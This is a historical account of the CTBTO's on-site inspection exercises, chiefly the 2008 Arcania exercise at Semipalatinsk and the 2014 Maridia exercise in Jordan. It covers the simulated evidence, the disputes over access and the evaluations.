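The next exercise in Kazakhstan, from 12 to 28 July 2005, was a "directed exercise", the commission's name for a trial of selected parts of an inspection. In the first half of the year, the secretariat had written step-by-step instructions for the initial overflight, gamma surveys and collecting radioactive samples. Experts from signatory states tried them out at Semipalatinsk, and the commission judged the instructions ready for a larger exercise. The team also tested radio communication, navigation and ways of managing data in the field.

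Other trials dealt with one technique at a time. In Slovakia in 2005, nine trainees set up seismometers on military land, where the hosts set off a small explosion to imitate aftershocks. That October, specialists spent four days in an Australian nature reserve surveying two underground features that geologists had already studied in detail, so they could check the instruments against known results. The commission practised radiation measurements at Chernobyl in June 2007 and electrical surveys in Hungary that October.

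These trials were good for finding faults in instruments and instructions, but they involved little of the argument over access that would take up much of a real inspection.

### A manual that nobody could finish

The operational manual was the hardest of the four tasks. Its chapter 6 covers inspections of suspected underground explosions on a state's territory, the most likely kind. In August 1998 the commission had a 68-page initial text of that chapter, according to the United Nations library's record of the *On-site inspection operational manual* (1998). A year later, two of the chapter's sections filled 109 pages in the *Drafting elements of on-site inspection operational manual* (1999).

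Delegations then began going through the whole draft together. By the end of 2002 they had completed a first reading of the chapters up to inspection preparations and had started on chapter 6. They finished the first reading in 2005, and in May the secretariat issued an annotated version recording the discussion. That version was still far from an agreed text, but it was a starting point for a second round of negotiation.

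Technical detail accounts for only part of the delay. The manual has to balance what inspectors need against what the inspected state may protect, and every government negotiating it could one day be on either side. Vague treaty language about managed access leads to disputes once delegations have to specify who may stand where, with which instrument. The preference for consensus also means that a reluctant delegation can delay agreement. A US diplomatic cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, shows that delegations were still negotiating the manual theme by theme in August 2009, including the roles and responsibilities of the inspected state.

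In 2002 some delegations began to favour keeping the manual easy to use and moving the operational detail into subordinate documents. The secretariat tested instructions of this kind in 2005. With them, it could make progress on how to fly a survey or take a sample while governments went on arguing about principles. For the 2008 exercise, the commission used a shortened test manual.

### The decision to rehearse a whole inspection

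The commission had planned a nearly full-scale exercise for 2007. Before then, it wanted a complete set of tested equipment, a list of trained surrogate inspectors, a finished draft of the manual and nearly all of the step-by-step instructions. In 2005 the secretariat concluded that it lacked the resources to achieve most of this in time. It proposed an integrated field exercise in 2008 instead, and Working Group B agreed. The commission opened a special account for the project, which gave it some flexibility to deal with the uncertainties of planning over several years.

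By the end of 2005, preparations for inspections had fallen well behind monitoring. The commission had installed 219 of its 321 planned monitoring stations, or 68 per cent, but had not yet considered specifications for drilling equipment or for the radios and other communication equipment that inspectors would carry. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2005* acknowledges that delegations were worried about this gap and presents the 2008 exercise as part of the response.

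The secretariat also revised its inspection strategy, dividing it into two phases. In the first, it would develop procedures and tools and refine them through periodic field exercises. It considered the exercises essential because nobody had ever carried out such an inspection. In the second, it would prepare to train inspectors and buy equipment for real use. Because this phase would be expensive, it would begin only when all 44 required states had ratified the treaty.

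The plan saved signatories from paying for an inspectorate that might wait decades for its first inspection, but it left the most expensive work to the 180 days between the last required ratification and the treaty's entry into force. The plan could succeed only if the exercises had already exposed most of the problems.

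## The 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan

The first integrated field exercise, IFE08, ran from 25 August to 25 September 2008. It was the commission's first simulation of an entire inspection, from one government's accusation against another to the signing of the inspectors' findings. For the exercise, the commission returned to Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests between 1949 and 1989, 340 of them underground.

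### The site, the players and the timetable

The inspection area measured 25 by 40 kilometres, the full 1,000 square kilometres that the treaty allows. It contained about 30 boreholes from Soviet tests, along with craters and derelict buildings. The commission wanted a remote site where old explosions had left real traces for the instruments to detect. The camp was at least four hours' drive from the nearest town.

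According to Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*, the commission spent about $6 million, not including 672,000 euros from the European Union or equipment from eight governments. Signatory states had approved the exercise in November 2007 despite what CTBTO described as continuing financial difficulties. About 200 people took part, with 50 tonnes of equipment that included tents, toilets and generators. Kazakhstan provided a helicopter and its pilots, and 12 of its ministries helped with the preparations, according to CTBTO's *Integrated on-site inspection exercise in Kazakhstan reaches a successful conclusion*.

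Governments had nominated the surrogate inspectors, who had completed a training course and passed a medical examination that included a psychological assessment. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) counts 47 of them, while CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* counts 49. Some replaced others partway through, so there were never more than 40 in the field. Wang Jun, a member of the commission's staff, led the inspectors. John Walker, a British disarmament expert, led the small group that played the inspected state. A control team supplied invented evidence and kept the exercise within the scenario, and evaluators followed both sides. Inspectors wore red caps, the inspected state's players and the control team wore blue, evaluators wore light blue, and observers from signatory states wore orange. China, Iran and Israel, none of which had ratified the treaty, sent observers. The US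 government sent none, but a few independent American specialists attended.

The team used 10 inspection techniques, according to Arms Control Today. Research fellows writing in a CTBTO collection (2026) list only 8 of a possible 17. Their list omits argon-37 measurement and electrical surveys, which the team also carried out, according to the annual report. Adding these two gives 10.

A real inspection could last up to 130 days. The commission shortened the exercise to 23 days, with field work on 17 of them, and Kazakhstan limited inspectors to six hours a day in the field for safety reasons. Wang complained that his team had too little time to cover such a large area.

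According to the annual report, the whole exercise followed the treaty's timetable. But a chartered aircraft had flown the equipment to Kazakhstan on 18 August, four days before the fictional event that set off the inspection. The inspectors travelled to a realistic deadline, but the exercise did not test whether the commission could pack and ship 50 tonnes of equipment within six days of a request.

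### Fiducia accuses Arcania

In the scenario, Kazakhstan became Arcania, a landlocked country of about 35 million people with a nuclear energy programme. Arcania had joined the CTBT but not the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had set off more than 20 underground nuclear explosions before closing its test site in 1989.

On 22 August, monitoring stations recorded a seismic event of magnitude 4.05 at that site. Arcania blamed a shallow earthquake about 20 kilometres from the location the International Data Centre had calculated. Its neighbour and rival Fiducia did not believe this, because it had seen increased military activity near the site and had detected caesium-137 a few days after the event. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and remains in old contamination, so the detection was weak evidence of a new explosion. Still, the imaginary Executive Council approved an inspection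 on 27 August.

The two sides met on 1 September in Almaty, which stood in for Arcania's capital, Utopium. Rebecca Johnson, the head of the Acronym Institute, attended as an observer and describes the opening in *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania* (Johnson, 2008). Walker accepted the inspection mandate but called the accusation an "unwarranted slur". He refused to admit Fiducia's observer, whom the scenario writers had named Colonel Ayam Aspay. He then announced a no-fly zone, a low-fly zone and several restricted sites, and argued that the treaty entitled the inspectors to only one overflight. He was largely right, since an inspected state cannot refuse the first flight but can negotiate over any others.

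The players took their parts seriously. The two sides had separate zones in the camp and ate at different times. According to AP's *Exercise aims for system to detect nuclear blasts*, Walker's team composed an Arcanian national anthem to the tune of "The Red Flag", and the inspectors reluctantly sang it at a barbecue.

### A slow start

The inspectors reached the camp on the evening of 3 September, after about 21 hours by train and most of a day on buses. Arcania's equipment specialist began checking their containers that night and found broken seals. The inspectors protested that many of the seals had been broken after the containers entered the country, but he insisted on checking the contents against his lists. More checks and a safety briefing took up the next morning, so the team postponed its first overflight.

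Rain, gales and freezing nights then grounded the helicopter for two more days. This was a serious loss, because the initial period lasted only nine days, from 4 to 12 September, and inspectors need the overflight early to decide where to send people on the ground.

Some of the basic equipment failed too. Impurities in Kazakh diesel repeatedly stopped the computer-controlled generators and cut off the camp's electricity, while simpler local generators ran without trouble. The Cinderella electric toilets, which burned waste, were also unreliable. The European Union's tents worked so well that one of the Kazakh hosts asked whether the team could leave a few behind.

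The exercise used real radiation precautions. Everyone in the camp wore a dosimeter to record their radiation exposure. Inspectors returning from the test site went through a decontamination tent, where staff checked them and their equipment before letting them back into the living area.

### What the inspectors measured

The team set out 28 small groups of seismometers to detect aftershocks, about one for every 36 square kilometres. A real inspection would use one for every 25, but Wang estimated that the 28 groups covered 80 to 90 per cent of the area. On 10 and 11 September the team recorded and located several explosions at the edge of the inspection area, each equivalent to only a few kilograms of dynamite, which local people had apparently set off. Because these explosions were not part of the exercise plan, they were probably the best test of any instrument used there.

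*Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* (Johnson 2008) reported at the end of the first week that the team had recorded no aftershocks to support Arcania's claim of an earthquake. In a real inspection, this would have counted against Arcania. But the earthquake was fictional, so there could be no aftershocks in the data unless the control team added them. Arms Control Today reports that reconciling real and artificial data caused difficulties throughout the exercise.

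Air and ground surveys mapped radiation, and the results matched a background survey done just before the exercise. Most hotspots came from Soviet tests.

The continuation period began on 14 September. The team took its first samples of argon-37. Inspectors drilled holes one metre deep, pumped the air into large plastic bags and took the bags back to camp. They praised a mobile detector supplied by China, which was small enough to fit in a van and had never been used in an inspection before.

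Matjaž Prah, who led the radiation group, told the commission's reporters that argon-37 does not occur naturally and called it "something like a smoking gun". Riedmann and Purtschert's measurements of natural argon-37 showed three years later that he was wrong. An inspector who trusted a positive reading from a one-metre hole in 2008 could have wrongly accused a country of a nuclear test.

The geophysical surveys were more convincing. A helicopter towed a magnetic sensor over most of the inspection area, and teams on foot used hand-held magnetometers, ground-penetrating radar and electrical instruments. The surveys detected changes in the groundwater and other effects of Soviet underground explosions, some of them more than 20 years old. This showed that the methods can detect nuclear explosions long after the event, but not that inspectors could find one without knowing where to look, because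 many of the old boreholes were visible from the surface. *On-Site inspections as a tool for nuclear explosion monitoring* (Arndt, Gaya-Pique and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to add the measurements to a database of the traces that nuclear explosions leave.

In all, the inspectors drove about 4,700 kilometres and flew about 2,600. They logged 353 hours of inspection work, which must be the combined hours of several groups working in parallel.

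### What the team could not do

IFE08 left out or replaced several parts of an inspection.

| Part of an inspection | What happened in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Soil samples | The hosts did not allow them |
| Air samples | The team collected them, and the control team invented the results |
| Radioactive xenon | Nobody measured it |
| Gravity mapping and active seismic surveys | The team did not use them |
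| Drilling | The organisers ruled it out because one hole would cost several million dollars |
| Executive Council | The organisers simulated its decisions |

Kazakhstan banned the inspectors from taking soil samples, possibly with the support of Russians who had once run the test site. The hosts cited safety and security, and may have been concerned that debris from a nuclear explosion can reveal how the bomb was designed. The ban was separate from Walker's team's efforts to protect Arcania's fictional secrets, and the inspectors had no way to appeal it.

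The sources differ on whether the team could analyse its air samples. Arms Control Today reports that the team could only collect them, while the annual report records that it analysed samples for argon-37. Perhaps the ban on analysis covered samples of open air but not gas from the soil.

Nevertheless, Wang told Arms Control Today, "Had there been OSI-relevant radionuclides present, we would have found them" (OSI stands for on-site inspection). The evidence for this is thin. The gamma instruments had given consistent readings, and the team had practised the steps of sampling and analysis. But nobody had hidden any radioactive gas for the inspectors to find, and the laboratory results they relied on were partly fictional.

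### A dozen planted clues

The control team could not set off a nuclear explosion for the exercise, so it planted objects for the inspectors to find. These injects included about a dozen oddities across the inspection area. The inspectors found trucks and trailers beside a borehole with no sign of construction, a patch of ground that had been scraped clean, an orange trailer and a tent with no obvious purpose, and a new-looking concrete platform about four metres wide on top of a borehole. Debris from 40 years of Soviet testing made the search harder.

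When the team sent its progress report on 12 September, it had identified several of these objects but could not tell whether they formed a pattern. The seismic survey had not shown where the original event took place. The team marked three areas as priorities and declined to rule out others.

The imaginary Council allowed the inspection to continue. Walker's team was annoyed that so much of the country remained under suspicion.

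### The dispute over the closed site

Arcania had kept one area closed to the inspectors since 1 September. Its officials said that soldiers were clearing unexploded shells from an old firing range there. The area was also inside the no-fly zone, so the team could not observe it from the air.

After several rounds of negotiation, Arcania made its first concession, allowing the helicopter to measure gamma radiation over the no-fly zone on condition that the inspectors left their cameras and binoculars behind. The two sides also discussed putting blinds over the helicopter's windows but dropped the idea, partly because they expected a bumpy ride.

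On 15 September, Arcania announced that the soldiers had finished and that inspectors could enter the area on the ground. At the same time, it declared a restricted-access site of two kilometres by two inside the area, the largest single site that the treaty's Protocol allows. Walker gave national security as the reason.

He then also confined inspectors to the northern part of the area and to certain routes, and set a 500-metre limit around three sides of the restricted site. If this limit meant that inspectors had to stay 500 metres back, the closed ground grew from 4 square kilometres to 7.5, and they lost the right to set up instruments at the site's boundary.

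Wang accepted the restricted site, but he argued that the inspected state has no right to decide where inspectors may go outside such a site, and he accused Arcania of breaking the treaty. Walker cited strict orders from Arcania's defence department and said, "Take it or leave it!" Wang refused and announced that the team would pack up the next day.

If the inspectors went home, Arcania would have to explain its refusal to the Executive Council. But the team would lose its only chance to find out what had happened, and a country hiding a real explosion might willingly explain itself to the Council to end the inspection.

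That evening Wang discussed the deadlock by teleconference with the person playing the Director-General. He then met Walker in private and proposed an extra flight with gamma detectors over the restricted site. Walker agreed, and the inspection continued.

The flight gave the team a view of closed ground that it had no right to demand. It was unlikely to be conclusive, though, because an explosion that traps its debris leaves little radiation on the surface. The annual report indicates that helicopters also flew magnetic instruments over the formerly closed ground, and these had a better chance of finding a steel-lined borehole.

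Wang came closest to the answer on 21 September, the second-to-last day of inspection activities. Walker gave in to the team's pressure and took him into the restricted site to see the orange trailer and the tent, but kept him at a distance. When Wang asked for an environmental sample, Walker scooped up some soil himself and gave it to him, which was either an exception to the hosts' ban or part of the role-play. Because Walker had chosen the soil, Wang could not do much with the sample.

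### An earthquake and an unfinished test

The inspectors found no evidence of a recent nuclear explosion, and in the scenario none had occurred. The event of 22 August was an earthquake, as Arcania had claimed, but Arcania had been preparing a nuclear test when it struck. The tent covered the borehole for the bomb, the trailer was to house the instruments, and a trench between them was for the cables.

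The CTBT does not prohibit preparing for a nuclear test. Its negotiators decided that such a ban would be too difficult to verify, because preparations leave few signs. Arcania had therefore not yet broken the treaty, although it had been hiding a plan to do so.

The team wrote up its preliminary findings in the camp and showed a draft to Arcania's representatives, who could comment on it. Wang stressed that the document contained facts and no judgment about what had caused the event. Both sides signed to acknowledge the contents without accepting or rejecting them. In its own account of the exercise, CTBTO concludes that an earthquake was the most probable cause and does not mention the unfinished test.

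Wang called this scenario "very dubious". The organisers had told his team to look for signs of an underground explosion, then based the scenario on something the treaty doesn't cover. He also pointed out that most states with nuclear weapons keep their test sites in usable condition, so inspectors could find similar trailers and boreholes in a country that had no plans to test.

Walker replied that a real inspection might find nothing, but inspectors must still examine every suspicious feature and decide whether it matters. He considered false leads a fair way to test inspectors.

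Walker's defence does not fully answer the objection. Inspectors can rule out an ordinary false lead by looking more closely. Here, a closer look might have misled them further, because a country about to test needs much the same borehole, trailer and cables as one that has just tested. Only radioactive material or signs of a cavity would distinguish the two, and the control team was inventing the radioactive evidence.

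The scenario was still useful. It tested managed access with a secret that was very incriminating but did not violate the treaty. It also casts doubt on the National Research Council's later view that a borehole casing or signs of containment work may be sufficient evidence, because governments applying that standard to Arcania could have convicted it of an explosion that never happened.

Malcolm Coxhead, the Australian expert who led the drafting of the operational manual, took part in the exercise but did not design the scenario. He thought the control team had found it harder than expected to write a credible and interesting story. He said that "it is not easy to simulate a nuclear explosion" and that they could not set off a real one.

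### The test manual

By 2005 the draft operational manual had reached 766 pages, with many points unresolved. For IFE08, Working Group B agreed on a 174-page test manual with only a handful of the square brackets that mark disputed text. Several governments made clear that they had accepted it only for the exercise and still had reservations about the operational manual.

Players soon ran into questions that the test manual did not settle. They argued over whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. They also asked whether inspectors who accidentally recorded something outside their mandate would have to delete everything from that trip or only the extra material. A state that wanted to end an inspection could use either question as a pretext.

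The commission's staff turned lessons from the exercise into proposed changes to the manual, which delegations debated in August 2009. A U.S. Department of State cable published by Scoop describes the meeting.

One change concerned the inspected state's duties. Staff reported that the experts who had volunteered to play Arcania had not known some of their main obligations under the treaty. A government facing a real inspection at a few days' notice might do no better. Staff proposed a list of the practical help a host should give, such as transport and a site for the camp. Delegations could not agree on it because it mixed legal duties with voluntary assistance. Slovakia feared that help with a camp could mean anything from pointing out a field to constructing a building.

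Another issue was the boundaries of the inspection area, which had turned out to need careful marking on the ground. Iran wanted both sides to agree before anyone marked a boundary. The United States, which had returned to these discussions that year, objected that there is sometimes no time to reach agreement when safety is at stake. They settled on requiring consultation instead.

Iran argued that inspectors would need at least 10 days to analyse the data from a seismic station, so stations that recorded for only two or three days would be of doubtful value. Staff replied that the whole analysis had taken four to five days during the exercise in Kazakhstan.

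The exercise also weakened the case for restricting satellite navigation, which some governments had opposed because it would let inspectors record the exact position of sensitive sites. The team used GPS throughout without trouble, and by 2008 many mobile phones had it too.

### The evaluation

A team of 10 outside experts and commission staff, led by Paul Stokes, evaluated the exercise. They watched the work in the field and in camp, interviewed participants and carried out a survey. The commission then held a debriefing workshop in Baden, near Vienna, from 1 to 5 December, with 79 participants from all the groups involved in the exercise. It also set up a log of lessons, which was to feed into a permanent database in 2009.

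The head of the commission's evaluation section told delegates in 2009 that evaluators did not always join the design of exercises early enough. Evaluators who join late can judge how well a team performed but have little influence over what the exercise tests, and the scenario was the most disputed part of IFE08.

Tibor Tóth, the commission's head at the time, called the exercise a "defining moment" and warned that it would be hard to repeat on a flat budget. About a third of his staff had been heavily involved for six months. The commission presented IFE08 as further proof that states could verify the treaty, hoping to persuade governments that had stayed out partly because they doubted this. The exercise supports the more modest claim that a multinational team could live and work at a remote site, operate most of its instruments and bargain its way past an obstructive host.

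Staff drew up an action plan for 2009 to 2013 that took account of the evaluation. The plan called for yearly trials of selected parts of an inspection, leading to another large exercise in 2013. Training would raise the number of surrogate inspectors from 50 to 100. According to the US cable, almost none of the new nominees had experience of nuclear matters or inspections. Money for inspection work was to rise by 23 per cent while the commission's overall budget stayed flat.

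Most delegations that spoke on the plan supported it, but Brazil and South Africa were not yet prepared to. Several governments complained that the plan was not tied to any definition of when the inspection system would be ready. Without such a definition, nobody could say how far IFE08 had brought the commission towards its goal.

By 2012 the commission was rehearsing separate phases of an inspection in Austria. Sweeney (2013), in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20*, reports considerable progress since 2008 in logistics, administration and planning. Equipment checks at the camp, which had taken up part of the inspectors' first day in Kazakhstan, still needed work.

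## The 2014 exercise in Jordan

After Kazakhstan, the commission practised the phases of an inspection separately before it attempted another full inspection. Its staff had planned the second large exercise for 2013, but it was delayed by a year. In October 2011 the signatory states approved a budget of $10.3 million for it, along with a series of smaller preparatory exercises (CTBTO, 2011).

### The build-up, 2009 to 2013

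A brochure that CTBTO published in 2013 describes the main steps.

| Date | Place | What the commission rehearsed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Finland | Aftershock monitoring and geophysical surveys |
| 2010 | Jordan | Visual observation on the ground, communications |
| April 2012 | Austria | The launch, from the request to the approved inspection mandate |
| September 2012 | Austria | Arrival, setting up the base, and departure |
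| May and June 2013 | Hungary | The search, up to a document of preliminary findings |
| Late 2013 | Jordan | Communications, and cameras that record light beyond the visible range |

The launch exercise covered steps that the organisers of IFE08 had completed in advance, such as choosing inspectors and packing equipment. In April 2012 the staff had five days after a fictional request to produce an inspection mandate, a search plan and a list of equipment, although hardly any inspectors travelled. Sweeney reports that the equipment database was not yet fully working, so staff struggled to list what they needed to ship. Several groups in the support centre shared responsibility for logistics, and each might have left an urgent job to another. The early planning went better because the treaty allows staff members to serve as inspectors, which let a small core team start planning the search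 before anyone arrived from abroad.

In September 2012 more than 90 people practised the arrival and departure phases of an inspection. With help from the Austrian military, they moved 65 tonnes of equipment and put up 17 tents within seven working days. Malcolm Coxhead, the Australian who had led the drafting of the operational manual, played the inspected state's chief representative. When the inspectors praised his side's cooperation, his side used the praise for political advantage, and the two sides then disputed the passage on cooperation in the findings document. The treaty requires inspectors to report how far a state cooperated, so a real government would have good reason to use such praise in the same way. The departure phase lasted only five or six hours and the inspectors had taken no measurements, so the exercise could not test how the two sides would agree on a document that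 contained results.

Eighty-three people from the secretariat and 19 signatory states reviewed both exercises in Vienna that autumn. They found that the equipment for processing and measuring gas samples would not be ready for the exercise in Hungary, so inspectors there could collect soil gas but not analyse it. The field laboratory was a bottleneck, and staff had to write or update 17 standard procedures and eight work instructions for that exercise alone.

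Participants disagreed about how obstructive the inspected state should be in an exercise. Some thought a very difficult opponent would teach inspectors skills they needed. Others wanted to wait until inspectors had reached a basic level of readiness, because such an opponent could stop the team's work.

Evaluators also joined earlier than they had for IFE08. Two years before the Jordan exercise, John Walker, who had played Arcania's chief representative in 2008, and a member of the commission's staff presented a draft method for evaluating it, with a possible scoring system. They still had to define words such as "timely" and "effective". The hardest question on their list was how ready the organisation was to carry out a real inspection.

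### Five weeks by the Dead Sea

IFE14 ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014, beginning with preparations in Austria. Jordan had won a competition among signatory states to host it. The inspection area covered about 1,000 square kilometres and rose from the shore of the Dead Sea, some 420 metres below sea level, to mountains of about 1,850 metres. Mackby (2015), a technical observer at the exercise, gives the fullest account of it in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*

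The team set up its base in a car park overlooking the Dead Sea and slept in a nearby hotel. After the September 2012 rehearsal, the leader of the inspectors had called a similar separation of working and sleeping quarters impractical. Mackby counts 200 scientists and experts from 44 countries, including 40 inspectors. *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016) gives a total of more than 250 from about 50 countries, perhaps because it includes more of the people who ran the exercise. Only about 25 people played the inspected state, so many of them had several jobs.

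The organisers compressed the timetable again. The initial period lasted 10 days, from 11 to 20 November, although the treaty allows up to 25. The continuation period ran from 22 November to 4 December.

The inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques, compared with 10 in 2008. They could now take soil samples, measure radioactive xenon, map gravity and carry out active seismic surveys, none of which the team had done in Kazakhstan. The organisers left out drilling and resonance seismometry, which uses background vibrations in the ground to look for cavities.

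They brought 150 tonnes of equipment, three times as much as in 2008. Mackby reports that the staff sealed all of it in containers and shipped it within the treaty's six days. But planners in 2012 had expected to ship the equipment in advance, as the commission did for Kazakhstan, so she may be describing the scenario's timetable rather than the actual one.

The United States government sent nobody to the 2008 exercise but participated fully in 2014. It sent experts from its national laboratories and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory chaired the group that designed the scenario, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had developed the system for collecting soil gas. Rose Gottemoeller, the senior State Department official for arms control, visited the exercise, according to CTBTO's *High level group observes IFE14's field activities*. China,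 Egypt, Iran and Israel also took part.

The exercise cost about $20 million. CTBTO's *IFE14* and Mackby both put the commission's regular budget at $10 million and contributions from governments at another $10 million. CTBTO counts nine contributing countries and Mackby ten, because she includes Jordan. Kimball (2014), in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, estimates the cost at $10.3 million, including equipment lent or given by governments, but that is the sum the signatory states approved in 2011, and it covered only the commission's own budget. The commission spent about $6 million of its own money on IFE08.

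### How the organisers simulated the explosion

Semipalatinsk had provided real boreholes and contamination, but nobody has ever tested a nuclear weapon in Jordan, so the organisers had to create every trace of a test. Experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the scenario, and several had worked on nuclear testing for many years. Hawkins's group, which began work in November 2012, used maps and aerial photographs to compare 150 possible locations. It wanted a place that suited all 15 techniques. It also wanted clues that would let the inspectors narrow their search in logical steps towards an answer that only the control team knew.

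The fictional explosion had a yield of 0.5 to 2 kilotons, according to *Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. That is 5 to 20 times the yield above which the National Research Council is confident that an inspection would find evidence. A real explosion of that size would therefore be one of the easier cases for inspectors, at least if some gas escaped.

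The organisers simulated the different traces in different ways:

- **The original tremor:** They modelled the seismic event on a computer and gave the inspectors the data.
- **Later tremors:** They set off three chemical explosions to produce real seismic signals.
- **Buried equipment:** They planted borehole casings and pipes at shallow depth for the geophysical instruments to find.
- **Changes on the surface:** They left freshly exposed ground and imported materials that the inspectors could spot from the air.

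Radioactivity was the hardest part to simulate. Bowyer (2015) explains in *Development and Implementation of Simulated Radionuclide Debris* that the most realistic method might have been to make fission products in a reactor and spread them on and below the ground. The designers instead chose sealed radioactive sources and contained gases, which were affordable and safe for the participants.

A research reactor at the University of Texas produced xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37 in proportions that matched the invented explosion. Xenon-131m is a high-energy form of xenon-131 and decays more slowly than xenon-133. The inspectors collected soil gas and took it to the laboratory at their base. There, a member of the control team put a long, trumpet-shaped tube of radioactive xenon between the sample and the analyser, so that the analyser measured real radioactive gas, as Aldener, Auer and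 colleagues describe in *The BUE24 Radionuclides Scenario and Updates Needed Before IFE*.

This method tested whether the inspectors sampled the right place and whether the laboratory could detect and identify the gas. The gas never travelled through rock or soil, so the exercise could not show whether an explosion under that quarry would have released any. It also could not show whether the inspectors had drawn their samples well, because the control team added the gas afterwards. Surface air leaking into a sampling hole would have diluted gas from a real explosion, but not gas added later.

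The control team also worked in Vienna. When the inspectors asked for more monitoring data, the control team and the International Data Centre sent datasets and injects through the support centre, according to *Operations Support Centre and International Data Centre Interactions during IFE14*.

### Alluvia accuses Maridia

In the scenario, the treaty had been in force for six months when the monitoring network recorded a magnitude 4 event at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October in Maridia, a fictional country in the Middle East. The event did not look like an earthquake to trained analysts. The network then detected xenon-133 coming from Maridia, and so did a station in neighbouring Alluvia.

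Alluvia requested an inspection, and the imaginary Executive Council approved it on 3 November. The exercise began after that vote, so participants did not have to persuade 30 governments to approve the inspection. Maridia expressed outrage at what it called false and unfounded accusations.

Four or five teams went into the field each day in convoys of five cars, escorted by Jordanian gendarmes. The inspectors and the Maridians checked every piece of equipment together before and after each trip, and reviewed the data together afterwards. They split each sample between the two sides and labelled both halves with barcodes. Working days lasted 12 to 14 hours.

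Some obstacles were not part of the scenario. The team had to bargain with Bedouin herders and get permission from private landowners before installing instruments or surveying their land. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day and destroyed some of the data.

The team made setting up seismometers an early priority and installed 18 stations, one for every 56 square kilometres. This network was sparser than the one in Kazakhstan and less than half as dense as a real inspection would use. The inspectors chose positions according to the estimated location of the event, so the network may have been denser near that location. Each station was a small array of four sensors about 100 metres across. Gestermann, Sick and colleagues (2016), in *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI*, report that the steep terrain caused considerable difficulties, which they had not expected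 after the build-up exercises in Austria and Hungary.

### From 29 areas to one quarry

The inspectors began with satellite images, flights over the whole area and drives along its roads. They looked for fresh landslides, scraped earth, new roads and roads that led nowhere. They drew a boundary, which they called a polygon, around each suspicious place on the map. By 20 November they had drawn 29 polygons and carried out 137 field missions, 35 of them for visual observation on the ground.

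By then the seismometers had recorded four local events. The inspectors identified one as an explosion and at least one as a possible aftershock. The organisers had staged three explosions, so the team may have correctly identified one of them. That would be a good result for the seismologists, though it would have complicated the scenario.

In its progress report of 22 November, the team noted a "discrepancy" between Maridia's account and the findings so far. The inspectors soon dropped most of the polygons in the south or gave them lower priority. Another flight and more ground visits contributed to this, as did an updated estimate of the event's location from the International Data Centre. Because the event was fictional, the new estimate must have come from the scenario, so the narrowing was only partly the inspectors' own work.

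Two polygons continued to interest the inspectors. In polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at a locked, grated door in a hillside, beside an area of newly laid stones. The inspectors suspected a tunnel. With Maridia's permission, they pushed a tube through the door and drew air from behind it into a sampler on a pickup truck. They later measured gravity at points on a grid they had marked out on the hill above.

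Polygon 29 was an old quarry. The inspectors saw a pipe with wires coming out of the ground, cracked buildings and a patch of freshly ploughed land. Satellite images showed that somebody had improved the road since September. The wires suggested instruments underground, and no other polygon combined so many clues, although an earthquake could also have cracked the buildings and a working quarry might well need a better road.

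On 26 November the team brought in geoprobes, truck-mounted machines that push holes up to about five metres into the ground. At the quarry, inspectors lowered tubes into the holes, drew soil air into a large balloon overnight and compressed it into a scuba tank to take back to the base. One of the Maridians kept repeating that the inspectors would find nothing and that Maridia was innocent.

The laboratory that analysed the gas used equipment from several countries. A Swedish instrument measured xenon, and a Chinese one, the only mobile device of its kind, measured argon-37. Both sat in a container developed by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

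By 2 December the inspectors had found xenon in several samples from the quarry. The final list included xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37. Elsewhere at the site, they had found iodine-131, another fission product. Gregor Malich, who led the inspectors, told the news agency IPS that geophysical surveys there had also found signs consistent with a recent underground nuclear explosion (*Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014).

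### Maridia's explanations

Maridia had an answer for almost everything.

| Finding | Maridia's explanation | How well it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic event of magnitude 4 | An earthquake, in a region where three tectonic plates meet | Plausible for the location, but the signal did not look like an earthquake |
| Xenon-133 in the air | A medical isotope factory to the south-west, at work from 20 to 31 October | Plausible for the air, but not for gas under one quarry |
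| Iodine-131 at the quarry | A spill from a groundwater study that used a radioactive tracer | Plausible, and hard to disprove after the event |
| Argon-37 in the soil | The gases did not come from a weapon | Weak evidence by itself, because limestone soils contain natural argon-37 |
| Xenon in the soil | The gases did not come from a weapon | Maridia had no convincing source for it |

The xenon in the soil was the strongest evidence. A plume from a factory spreads over a wide area, so Maridia would have had to explain why several samples from one old quarry contained so much xenon. Charles Carrigan, the Livermore physicist behind the tracer-gas experiments in Nevada, played a senior member of the Maridian side. He acknowledged during the exercise that his side would find the xenon very hard to explain without a nuclear explosion.

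The other evidence mattered mainly in combination. An earthquake, a factory release and a tracer spill can each happen, but Maridia's explanation required all three within a few weeks, with the spill at the same quarry where the inspectors found wires in the ground. This argument is strong because the scenario's designers placed the main clues together. In a real inspection, the gas might come up a kilometre from the nearest suspicious pipe, or not at all.

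On 6 December the two sides signed the document of preliminary findings, though Maridia still maintained that the event was an earthquake. One expert told Mackby that the levels of gas could count as "strong evidence of a nuclear explosion". Only governments could draw that conclusion. The plan drawn up in 2012 ended the exercise before the Executive Council's review of the report, so nobody had to decide whether a few gas samples were enough to show that a state had broken the treaty.

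In the 2014 scenario, Maridia had violated the treaty, unlike Arcania in 2008. Some participants found this scenario more plausible and technically credible than the 2008 one.

### Disputes over access

The best-documented quarrel was over a pipe at polygon 18. An inspector was wiping it for radioactive traces when its cap came off in his hand. He should have asked permission before touching it. Maridia's senior representative demanded an explanation, warned, "You will not go back to the site if this happens again," and hinted that the inspector might have to leave. The inspector replied that the hinge had been broken and that nobody was more surprised than he was.

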